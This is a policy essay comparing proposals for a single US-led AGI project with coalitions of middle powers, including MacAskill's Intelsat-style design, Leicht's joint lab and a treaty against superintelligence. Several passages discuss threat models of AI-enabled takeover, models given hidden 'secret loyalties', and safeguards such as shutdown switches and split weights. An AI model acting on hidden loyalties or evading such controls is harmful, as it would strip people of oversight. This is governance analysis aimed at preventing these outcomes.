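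## Proposals for one state-led project

Some writers on AI policy recommend that labs and allied governments stop building frontier models separately and join one project led by the United States. A junior member would give up the right to compete in exchange for a share in a system it could not build alone. South Korea is doing nearly the opposite by paying for a model that no outsider can withdraw.

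### Aschenbrenner's Project and "Intelsat for AGI"

Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that the US government would take charge of building AGI by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks), perhaps in a joint venture under defence contracts like Boeing's. Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

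Under Aschenbrenner's proposal, Britain would contribute DeepMind, Japan and South Korea would contribute their part of the chip supply chain, and other allies would contribute their industry. He expects these allies to provide "helpful checks and balances" and suggests the Quebec Agreement as a model, but he does not give them votes. The companies could sell civilian products once the most dangerous period was over, much as Boeing went from bombers to the 707 airliner. Countries outside the alliance would share the peaceful benefits, and the alliance would promise not to attack them with superintelligence, provided they did not build their own.

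By December 2026 Washington had announced or floated measures far more limited than these proposals, and none would put a lab under government command. President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force in October to coordinate federal agencies, according to RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026). He also said the government "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (CoinGape, *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*). His model is Intel, where the government bought about 9.9 per cent and got no board seat. The Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science, has just over $5 billion for 278 projects (Stan, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, 2026). Japan is its first foreign partner and will reportedly pay $500 million in return for data and American technology (CoinGeek, *US taps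 Japan for $1B AI supremacy mission*).

The philosopher William MacAskill sets out a more exact design in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought. His model is Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite communications network. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI, pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt, and ban frontier training anywhere else. MacAskill is tentative about all this, and *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of the work as research that Forethought does not plan to continue.

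The United States would own 52 per cent of the project and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them, and each would invest in proportion to its share. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The eight would have to invest $150 billion of that, or about $19 billion each on average, more than five times what South Korea plans to spend on its frontier project. In return they would get profits, votes and the right to buy the best chips. Countries that stayed out but agreed not to train frontier models would get a small share of the profits and limited access to the project's models. Any country that trained frontier models without permission would lose all AI-related trade.

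### Theft, delay and a chain of command

Aschenbrenner thinks that security alone would justify a government project. A developer loses its lead if a rival steals its model's weights (the trained parameters). *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. A private company cannot vet its staff the way an intelligence agency can, or defend a data centre against a military attack.

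Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine this claim in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They agree that a merged project would be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer security systems to break and more money to spend on security. But it would be a more tempting target, and if it were big enough, it would have more people and buildings to infiltrate than the separate labs had. The government could also provide or require the same protection at several labs. The risk of theft is therefore a good reason to involve the government, but a weaker reason to merge the labs.

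The safety argument for a single project is that it could delay training when necessary. Aschenbrenner imagines leaders deciding, after ambiguous safety tests, whether to delay the next training run by three months. A lab with rivals close behind can hardly accept such a delay, as the race model behind OpenAI's promise shows. However, the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind in early December, so the delay could use up the whole lead.

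Labs could also slow down together without merging. *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both called for limits on all developers on 30 November. Dario Amodei suggested that Congress consider a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", since large labs can absorb the cost of such rules and start-ups cannot. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal in September, Congress had passed nothing. Hadshar and Davidson prefer several regulated projects to one, but admit they could be wrong if regulation fails to restrain the race. After the events of autumn 2026, regulation looks more acceptable to the labs than it did in 2024, but no more certain to be enacted.

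Aschenbrenner also argues that no company's chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. Democratic governments have courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders, he says, whereas the labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". DeepMind's ethics board is evidence for his view of those structures. But the checks on a government work partly because a president needs thousands of officers and officials to carry out an order, any of whom can refuse, and a president with an AI workforce would need far fewer people.

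### What several labs can do that one cannot

Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no competitors with staff who can judge its systems and a commercial reason to expose their faults. It would also be easier to hide a "secret loyalty" in its models, meaning training that makes a model serve one person or group while it appears to serve everybody. And the project could keep its best models to itself, since no rival would be selling anything as good.

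A merged project would also be likely to rely on one set of safety methods, so one mistake could affect everything it built. Suppose there are three labs, each with different methods and a 20 per cent chance of missing a particular dangerous fault. If all three examine every model and any of them can stop its release, the fault gets through only when all three miss it, which happens 0.8 per cent of the time. But if each lab builds its own faulty model and checks only that one, the chance that at least one reaches the public is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent. A single project with one set of methods has a 20 per cent chance of failing. Three labs are thus much safer than one if they can inspect and stop each other, and much more dangerous if they cannot. (Real labs share methods and staff, so they would miss many of the same faults, and the true benefit of mutual checking would be smaller.)

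A single project could hire competing safety teams to get some of this benefit, but its director could dissolve them. Hadshar and Davidson argue that all internal checks have this weakness, because a monopoly keeps them only as long as its policy stays the same, whereas a company with competitors must keep selling good products to survive.

### How China might respond

Pooling American computing power should increase the US lead over China, but China might pool its own in response. The American project might then be no further ahead, and a government that had merged its labs to beat China would find it politically harder to pause.

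In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) also warn that a race to superintelligence could lead to war. Their argument does not depend on labs merging, but it applies strongly to a merged project. China keeps pace if its spies can steal from the project, but if they cannot, China may see an approaching threat to its survival and attack the data centres. Concentrating the work to secure it would make a single attack more effective.

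They think both countries would prefer mutual restraint if they could trust each other. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, mutual racing 1, racing alone 2 and being left behind 0. If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Restraint is better when *p* is above one in nine, so even imperfect inspections could sustain an agreement. But this result depends on giving racing alone a low value because of the risks of war, loss of control and dictatorship. A government that valued racing alone at 12 would race whatever it expected the other side to do. Trump's remark in September that "Whoever wins AI wins" suggests that he values winning highly.

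### Facts that would tip the balance

American companies own far more computing power than Chinese ones, so China may be unable to keep up with a merged American project. Hadshar and Davidson accept that this would count against their view, because a longer lead would give the project more time for safety work.

The answer also depends on how likely loss of control is without a merger. Suppose a merger cuts that risk by a third but adds 5 percentage points to the risk of dictatorship. If the risk of losing control starts at 9 per cent, the merger removes 3 points and adds 5, which raises the overall risk. If it starts at 30 per cent, the merger removes 10 points and adds 5, which lowers it. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, lower than many of their colleagues do, which helps to explain why they worry more about who runs the project.

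Better oversight would reduce the added 5 points. Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting a central project to initial model training and safety tests, and requiring it to share nearly all its capability with private companies. The companies would adapt the models and compete to sell them. Hadshar and Davidson have not seen a design that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring its limits.

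### What junior members could block

MacAskill's design requires a simple majority for most decisions, which the United States has by itself. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model and what values to train into it, require two-thirds of the votes, about 15 percentage points more than the United States has. It could get the remaining votes from countries that join later, without the vote of any other founder.

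MacAskill's summary closes this gap by also requiring two-thirds of the nine founders to agree, so any four could block a major decision. His draft treaty omits that rule and lets companies buy shares but not vote. If companies bought all the 23 per cent on offer and their shares were excluded from the vote count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent, and could make every major decision alone. An ally should insist on the founders' rule before paying anything.

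Intelsat's voting rules gave allies a modest say. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States began with about 60 per cent of the votes in 1964 but needed another 12.5 points for important decisions. For some, including budgets and launches, it needed only another 8.5 after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped the American share at 40 per cent.

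Washington had promised to renegotiate mainly as a concession to the Europeans. All sides expected the American technical lead to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's position in the later talks. With AGI, the lead might grow instead. MacAskill's draft nevertheless lets the permanent terms wait until five years after AGI arrives or until 2045, whichever comes first. By then the junior members may have little bargaining power left.

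The draft treaty lets the project inspect how members train their own large models, but gives members no matching right to inspect the project. It also has no exit clause. A country that left would lose its AI trade if it resumed frontier training without permission, and would depend on the project as an outsider if it did not resume. A useful exit right would have to include chips on the country's own soil, engineers who had worked on the models, and perhaps a copy of a recent model, though each extra copy would increase the risk of theft.

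### After one member gains a decisive advantage

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how, if AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the first project might build an army, disarm other states without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from catching up, though it describes this scenario as speculative. If the United States gained control of such a system, votes and profit shares would have value only if it chose to honour them. The plan in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, under which foreigners would buy shares in AI companies, has the same problem because an American government could seize the shares.

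A threat to withhold chip-making equipment works earlier, while the United States still needs more chips. Inspection is also most useful early, when inspectors can warn the other members that one of them is pulling ahead. Once that member is far ahead, inspectors could report a seizure of power but not stop it.

MacAskill proposes two physical safeguards against an American takeover. The leaders of all the founders would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, which nobody could unlock without the consent of six founders. Half the data centres would be in the United States, where soldiers could disconnect the switches. Switches in Germany or Japan would stay connected longer, but they could shut down at most the half of the data centres outside the United States.

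Split weights would be harder to get around if the system could not run without the partners' continuing consent. MacAskill says only that the founders should split the weights if this is technically feasible. The protection disappears once the United States has a complete working copy, so the partners would have to split the weights before the model became dangerous, and do the same for each successor. The United States may also not accept this rule, since six of the other eight founders could unlock the model without U.S. consent.

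Another approach is to prevent the advantage from arising. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring a leading developer to sell other projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. If effective computing power grew tenfold a year, the buyers would be a year behind. If it grew 100,000-fold in a year, a possibility that MacAskill takes seriously, they would be only about ten weeks behind. The rule shortens the lead as progress speeds up, but it gives more projects access to powerful models.

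The project could also train its AI to refuse to help any one country or person seize power. Under MacAskill's draft, members would set such limits by a two-thirds vote. This safeguard would still work in an American data centre, unless whoever held the weights retrained the model. The partners would need to inspect the training to check that it didn't give the model a secret loyalty. The US government might not agree to this, since the Pentagon treated Anthropic's power to train refusals into Claude as a security risk.

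## Proposals for a coalition of middle powers

An ally that joined an American AGI project would be staking its future on one superpower. Amadori and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, call this the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power backs the United States or China and hopes that its patron will spare it after winning the AI race. They think most middle powers would do better to act together. Other writers have proposed coalitions to build a frontier model or to bargain for access, among other purposes.

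### The Vassal's Wager

Amadori and colleagues assume that once AI can do most AI research, the country with the best AI will also improve it fastest, so its lead will keep growing. The race then ends in one of three ways: one superpower gains a decisive strategic advantage, people lose control of the AI, or a superpower that is falling behind attacks its rival before it is too late. A middle power that has chosen a patron therefore needs four things to go right:

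- The patron wins the race.
- The patron keeps control of its AI.
- The superpowers avoid a major war.
- The patron respects its ally's independence afterwards, when nobody could force it to.

Suppose, for illustration, that the four conditions have chances of 60, 70, 80 and 70 per cent, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all four hold is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent, so the wager fails roughly three times in four.

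That calculation makes deferring look worse than it is. Loss of control or a war between superpowers would also harm countries that backed nobody. In the example, the chance of avoiding both is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 per cent, whatever a single country chooses. These dangers are a reason not to defer only if another choice would make them less likely.

| Choice | Chance of avoiding both disasters | Chance of then staying independent | Overall chance |
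|---|---|---|---|
| Back one superpower | 56% | 42% | 24% |
| Stay out alone | 56% | 35% | 20% |
| Join a coalition that reduces the danger | 75% | 35% | 26% |

The 42 per cent is the chance that the patron wins and then respects its ally (0.6 × 0.7). The 35 per cent is an invented figure for the chance that the winner leaves an uncommitted country alone. On these figures, a country that can only act alone should take the wager. A coalition is better if it can raise the chance of avoiding disaster from 56 to more than 67 per cent, which would be hard for states that build no frontier AI.

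Leicht's *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes a case for choosing a patron. If the superpowers share their best models only with trusted partners, he wrote, a middle power has to make itself indispensable to one superpower and prove that it can guard secrets. Chatham House similarly considers deliberate alignment the most coherent path for many middle powers. Both arguments depend on a patron that still needs its allies, whereas Amadori and colleagues describe one that no longer does. They admit that the future is much harder to predict if progress stalls before AI automates its own research. The United States would then still need Dutch machines and Korean memory chips, and deferring to it would be much less risky.

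### A joint frontier lab

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht asks what it would take for allies to build a frontier model themselves. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that his educated guess was $500 billion over four years and about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, 300 times as many as South Korea plans to buy for its frontier project. He thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders. They could afford the project, which would cost about half a per cent of their combined economic output each year.

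Governments would put the money into a new company that worked like an existing frontier lab and hired engineers from its competitors. Each government would appoint one "czar" to deal with the company and would otherwise leave it alone. Leicht sees no reason to experiment with the structure, because only one way of building a frontier model has worked so far.

Other supporters think a joint model would be far cheaper. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), co-written by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, projected that the leading computing cluster would cost about $21 billion in 2028. It counted the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips in the G7 countries outside the United States, against 1,079,000 in the United States. Abecassis and colleagues hoped the coalition could make up the difference with better methods and with talent, since 87 of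 the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

Leicht's estimate is more than twenty times as high, partly because it covers four years of competition instead of one cluster. His figure is probably closer to the cost of matching the leaders, given what the big American companies spend each year. The cheaper plan is also behind schedule. Abecassis and colleagues expected five European "gigafactories", large data centres with public funding, by 2027, but Brookings now expects the first in mid-2028. The EU has since invited bids for up to seven. If each held 100,000 chips, the seven together would provide less than a quarter of what Leicht thinks the project needs.

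*Capability club*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations in February 2026, proposes that the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea fund joint research into alternatives to today's methods, such as AI that learns to act in the physical world. They would share their supercomputers and offer the results to poorer countries. Rules for AI would come later, because most of the proposed members are more interested in innovation. The club could catch up at little expense if today's methods reach their limits soon. Otherwise, it will have spent little, but its members will still depend on American models. Leicht expects research of this kind to produce its first results after American superintelligence is already in use.

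The United States could obstruct a joint lab by refusing to license chip exports to it, or by stopping American companies from selling it the coding agents that now do much of a frontier lab's work. It could also retaliate in unrelated areas by imposing tariffs or, as it did with Ukraine, withholding intelligence. Leicht hopes that the coalition could get its chips by threatening to limit supplies of chip-making equipment, and that Washington would not take the project seriously until the chips had arrived. These hopes seem incompatible, because a threat to ASML's deliveries of that equipment would get Washington's attention immediately.

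Washington could stop the project more cheaply by buying off one member. Leicht imagines it offering Britain huge data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls. Suppose the finished model would be worth $20 billion a year to each of six members, and the project would collapse if any member left. Washington could end it by offering one member slightly more than $20 billion a year, and the six would together lose a model worth $120 billion a year.

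As a remedy, he proposes that governments hand over most of the money at the start, with no refunds. This gives a member little reason to stay, because it can't recover the money either way. But the remaining members could carry on without it, so Washington would have to buy off several of them to stop the project. To keep members from leaving, the project also needs to offer something they would lose by leaving, such as a share in the model and guaranteed computing power to run it.

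Leicht himself does not expect any of this to happen. He still prefers tying allied industries to American AI, the strategy that Caffarra attacks, but would change his mind if Washington blocked such deals.

### Pooled purchasing and chokepoints

Brookings proposes a coalition that would share only the things that need scale, such as large training runs and data centres, and leave each country to build its own applications. The coalition would focus on AI for hospitals, power grids, ports and other places where buyers care who controls the system. Brookings calls this approach "modular sovereignty" and suggests starting with Japan's Noetra project.

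Governments would support it mainly as customers. Public bodies in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. If they reserved 1 per cent of that for AI from member countries, suppliers could count on €20 billion a year, twice the public money on offer for the gigafactories. Companies could borrow against the orders, and the EU would not need new common debt or taxes, which require unanimous agreement. But a hospital that must buy from the coalition may pay more for a worse product, a cost that doesn't appear in any budget. Brookings expects the whole effort to cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, so it is not much cheaper than Leicht's project.

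Europe has organised such efforts both well and badly. Airbus had its own capital, binding orders from airlines and one company responsible for delivering aircraft. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had a standards association, little money and no product that anyone was responsible for, and it never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. Airbus's pace is discouraging, though, since it first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, 33 years after its founding.

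Member states also make things that American AI companies need. Brookings advises against using these to apply pressure, because that would invite a confrontation, and hopes that mutual dependence will encourage restraint. In a reply to Leicht in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj instead recommends that governments pool their chokepoints, including ASML's machines, Korean memory, Japanese chip-making equipment and Canadian and Norwegian energy, and use them to bargain for access to frontier models.

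The reply concedes that ASML has given the Netherlands almost no leverage, because Washington can press one small ally on security, finance and trade at once. A united group could withstand more pressure. The best argument for trying pooled bargaining first is that, although the politics would be as difficult as for a joint lab, members would find out whether others defected without having spent $500 billion. If the group held together, it could go on to build a model. But a failed threat would give the United States a reason to develop its own replacements faster, which would leave the coalition with less to bargain with next time.

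Brookings' restraint, by contrast, may do too little to deter Washington from a cut-off. According to Leicht, Washington did not seriously consider the effect on allies when it shut down Fable 5, so it may overlook their interdependence if nobody mentions it. A coalition could announce in advance how it would respond, for example by delaying new equipment orders until the cut-off ended. That would be less provocative than an open-ended threat and easier for members to carry out.

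This plan is also the quickest because the chokepoints already exist, but they won't last indefinitely. Amadori and colleagues expect that a superpower could build its own supply chain within a few years.

### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

Amadori and colleagues' follow-up paper proposes that middle powers try to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Members would accept limits on AI development and inspections to check them. The paper suggests borrowing these rules from an existing plan, MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from a Californian institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI expects the United States and China to lead the agreement. Amadori and colleagues want to begin without them and put pressure on them to join, in three ways:

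- **Trade.** Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the treaty and restrict imports of their AI services.
- **Penalties.** As an outsider crossed a series of agreed red lines, members would move from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
- **Force.** In extreme cases members could treat dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

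Members would impose each penalty together so that the target could not single one out for retaliation. The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's output and 20 per cent of its population. The authors hope that as the treaty gained members, each superpower would see that it could badly weaken the other by joining, and that the last one outside would face the rest of the world alone.

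The population threshold is harder to reach than the economic one. The EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea produce roughly 30 per cent of the world's output but have only about 9 per cent of its people. The treaty would therefore need India or several other populous countries, which may be reluctant to risk their growth over a danger they think remote.

The paper cites the treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear proliferation as precedents for restricting trade with outsiders. But Washington and Moscow supported both of those treaties, whereas the proposed treaty would target the two strongest countries. The chemical weapons treaty took effect only in 1997, after more than a decade of negotiation. Its members gave up weapons that few of them wanted to use, while members of the proposed treaty would lose products that their companies use every day. The June order cut off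 access to two American models for 18 days, but a treaty member could lose access to all American models until the United States joined.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments might lose their ability to restrain AI, argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably also be worried enough to punish others. This is less convincing for middle powers, since a country with no frontier lab gives up little by promising not to build superintelligence, so signing does not show that it would risk a war to enforce the agreement. Amadori and colleagues' earlier paper also called nuclear threats by middle powers "exceedingly shaky", because the red lines would be vague and carrying out the threat would be catastrophic.

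Their proposal is the only coalition plan aimed directly at the disasters that harm everybody, and it also has the least time to work. They think diplomacy and trade might be enough if the treaty came early, but a superpower that believed it was close to total victory might accept years of isolation to achieve it.

### Access, factories and AI that refuses to attack

Forethought published a different plan in May 2026. It advised middle powers not to develop frontier models, because they are unlikely to catch up. Instead, it recommended that they help the United States stay ahead of China and, in return, insist on access to American AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces.

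Access to AI might be enough to keep middle powers prosperous. AI creates wealth only when combined with things such as factories, skilled workers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. The makers of a general-purpose technology often keep only a small part of its value, particularly if they compete with one another. Forethought therefore wants middle powers to build robots, batteries, solar panels and chips, which AI will make more valuable.

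To secure access, middle powers could use American AI widely, invest in the companies and host their data centres. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a country could offer a lab a gigawatt of capacity within about two years, and the lab would promise in return to provide every model it sells in the United States. He prefers deals with labs to deals with the American government, because the labs would then have a reason to lobby against restrictions on the countries hosting their data centres. He admits that such a promise guarantees only equal treatment. It would not have helped in June, when Americans lost Fable 5 too, and it would not cover a restricted model such as Mythos.

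Leicht expects that allies will need approved security and no worrying ties to China to get access to restricted models. Forethought also wants middle powers to cultivate China as an alternative supplier and to be willing to sell it chips and chip-making equipment if Washington refuses them access. This advice conflicts with the conditions Leicht expects. G42 had to give up its Chinese suppliers before it could get American chips, so a country that prepares seriously to switch to China may lose the access it was trying to protect. The threat to switch is also more believable from a country that does not rely on American troops.

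If the United States pulled far ahead anyway, its allies would demand a pause. Failing that, they would ask it to build superintelligence that refuses to help crush other countries. The United States could still grow as rich as it liked, and would give up only the ability to conquer its allies. In return, the allies would keep trading with it and not attack its data centres.

Forethought acknowledges that a promise like this would bind the United States only if no later government could retrain the AI, replace it or send soldiers to switch it off. Americans would have to give a machine permanent military and political power, which many would think insane. Foreign inspectors could not verify the arrangement by watching the training alone, because they would also need to know whether people could still overpower the AI afterwards. Forethought compares making that judgement to predicting who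 would win a civil war.

It suggests starting now with smaller demands, such as access to the instructions that govern AI in the American government and a requirement that military AI obey international law. The Pentagon fought Anthropic for months over two narrow limits, so allies should expect resistance even to these smaller demands. But they lose little by asking, and they have more to offer now than they will once the United States no longer needs their factories.

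### What middle powers have agreed so far

Chatham House (2026) concluded in March that the politics and economics of AI made international coordination nearly impossible, and that governments should prepare to act after a crisis. Two smaller crises followed that year, the June shutdown and the summer's break-ins by AI agents.

On 21 September, twenty countries and the European Commission, led by Norway and Finland, responded with a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories asked for mandatory tests before release, shared reports of serious incidents and a possible international institution to set standards and verify them. France joined within days. Neither superpower signed, and the first signatories did not include Britain, Japan or South Korea, which Leicht expects to stay closest to Washington.

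Britain has been deliberately cautious about working with other middle powers on AI security. In April its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised to do so but said this should not be seen as weakening ties with the United States (ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*). Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to do more, especially during its G20 presidency. In October Britain renewed a partnership with Canada that covers common security standards, sharing of sensitive information and coordinated model tests (text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, 2026).

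In November six countries and ten companies endorsed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The companies agreed to some independent testing and to early warnings of danger, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* says it is unclear how anyone will enforce these commitments. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, a law professor says such promises never work without regulators to follow them up.

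Governments have pooled some computing power too. According to BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*, Canada joined the EU's supercomputing network in October, so its researchers can apply to use Germany's JUPITER, which has about 24,000 processors, less than 1 per cent of the number in Leicht's plan. Canada also bought a stake in the AI company Cohere, which is in effect taking over Germany's Aleph Alpha.

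Middle powers have agreed on statements, tests and shared use of existing machines. None has committed money it cannot take back or threatened to withhold anything from a superpower. The joint lab and the treaty would need one or the other within a year or two. Leicht thinks each six months of delay adds at least $100 billion to the cost of a joint lab, which would put the cost at about $600 billion by December 2026. A four-year project starting in 2027 would finish around the end of 2030.

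Whether that is too late depends on how fast AI improves. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), which offers about $10 million for work on these questions, predicts AI that can automate AI research within a decade, and possibly much sooner. If such AI arrives in 2028, middle powers will have only their chokepoints and whatever access they have negotiated. If it arrives in 2035, they will have time to build up an industry through binding purchases, and perhaps to develop a joint model.

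### One more racer or one more check

A joint lab could make the race more dangerous if it succeeded. In the race model behind OpenAI's promise to stop competing, a new entrant puts pressure on the leader only if it becomes the leader's closest rival. A coalition lab a year behind the leader would change little, because Chinese labs are already closer than that. Members would be building the lab because they distrusted Washington, and distrust also makes the race more dangerous.

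Leicht also points out that if an allied lab stayed four months behind and released its models openly, the United States would have only four months to prepare defences against each new dangerous ability before everybody had it.

A third frontier project would also complicate an agreement to slow down. *The Closing Window* notes that a deal could currently start with the United States and China, each of which would bring in its allies, and that every additional developer is another party to satisfy. Suppose each party has an independent 70 per cent chance of agreeing. The chance of a deal is then 49 per cent with two parties and 34 per cent with three. But the governments that signed the September statement already want international controls. If the coalition were certain to agree, adding it would not lower the chance of a deal, and if its pressure also raised the other two parties' chances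 to 80 per cent each, that chance would rise to 64 per cent.

Supporters of a joint lab can argue that it would get middle powers into the negotiations. An adviser quoted in BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* said in June that if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", because Canada had too little to bargain with. A coalition with a frontier model could offer to stop development if the others did. The model would also give some protection against domination by one government, although Forethought accepts that a world with more strong powers could be more prone to war and reckless competition.

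A lab would serve this purpose only if its founders planned for it. They could write the conditions for a pause into the founding agreement and admit foreign inspectors from the first day. Leicht's design, in which governments stay out of the engineers' way and communicate through a few czars, is poorly suited to that because it is meant to help the lab catch up as fast as possible. A lab that had just spent $500 billion catching up would find it very hard to stop.

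Middle powers can check other countries' models without building one. Astralis Foundation suggests that they act as independent evaluators and as neutral inspectors of an agreement between the superpowers. One year of Leicht's project would cost about as much as 1,500 evaluation institutes the size of Britain's. Evaluators still need access to the models, and Britain's have it only by invitation. A coalition could make access a condition of selling AI in all its members' markets, as the EU already does in its own. Few companies would give up the European, Canadian, Australian and Japanese markets to avoid an inspection.
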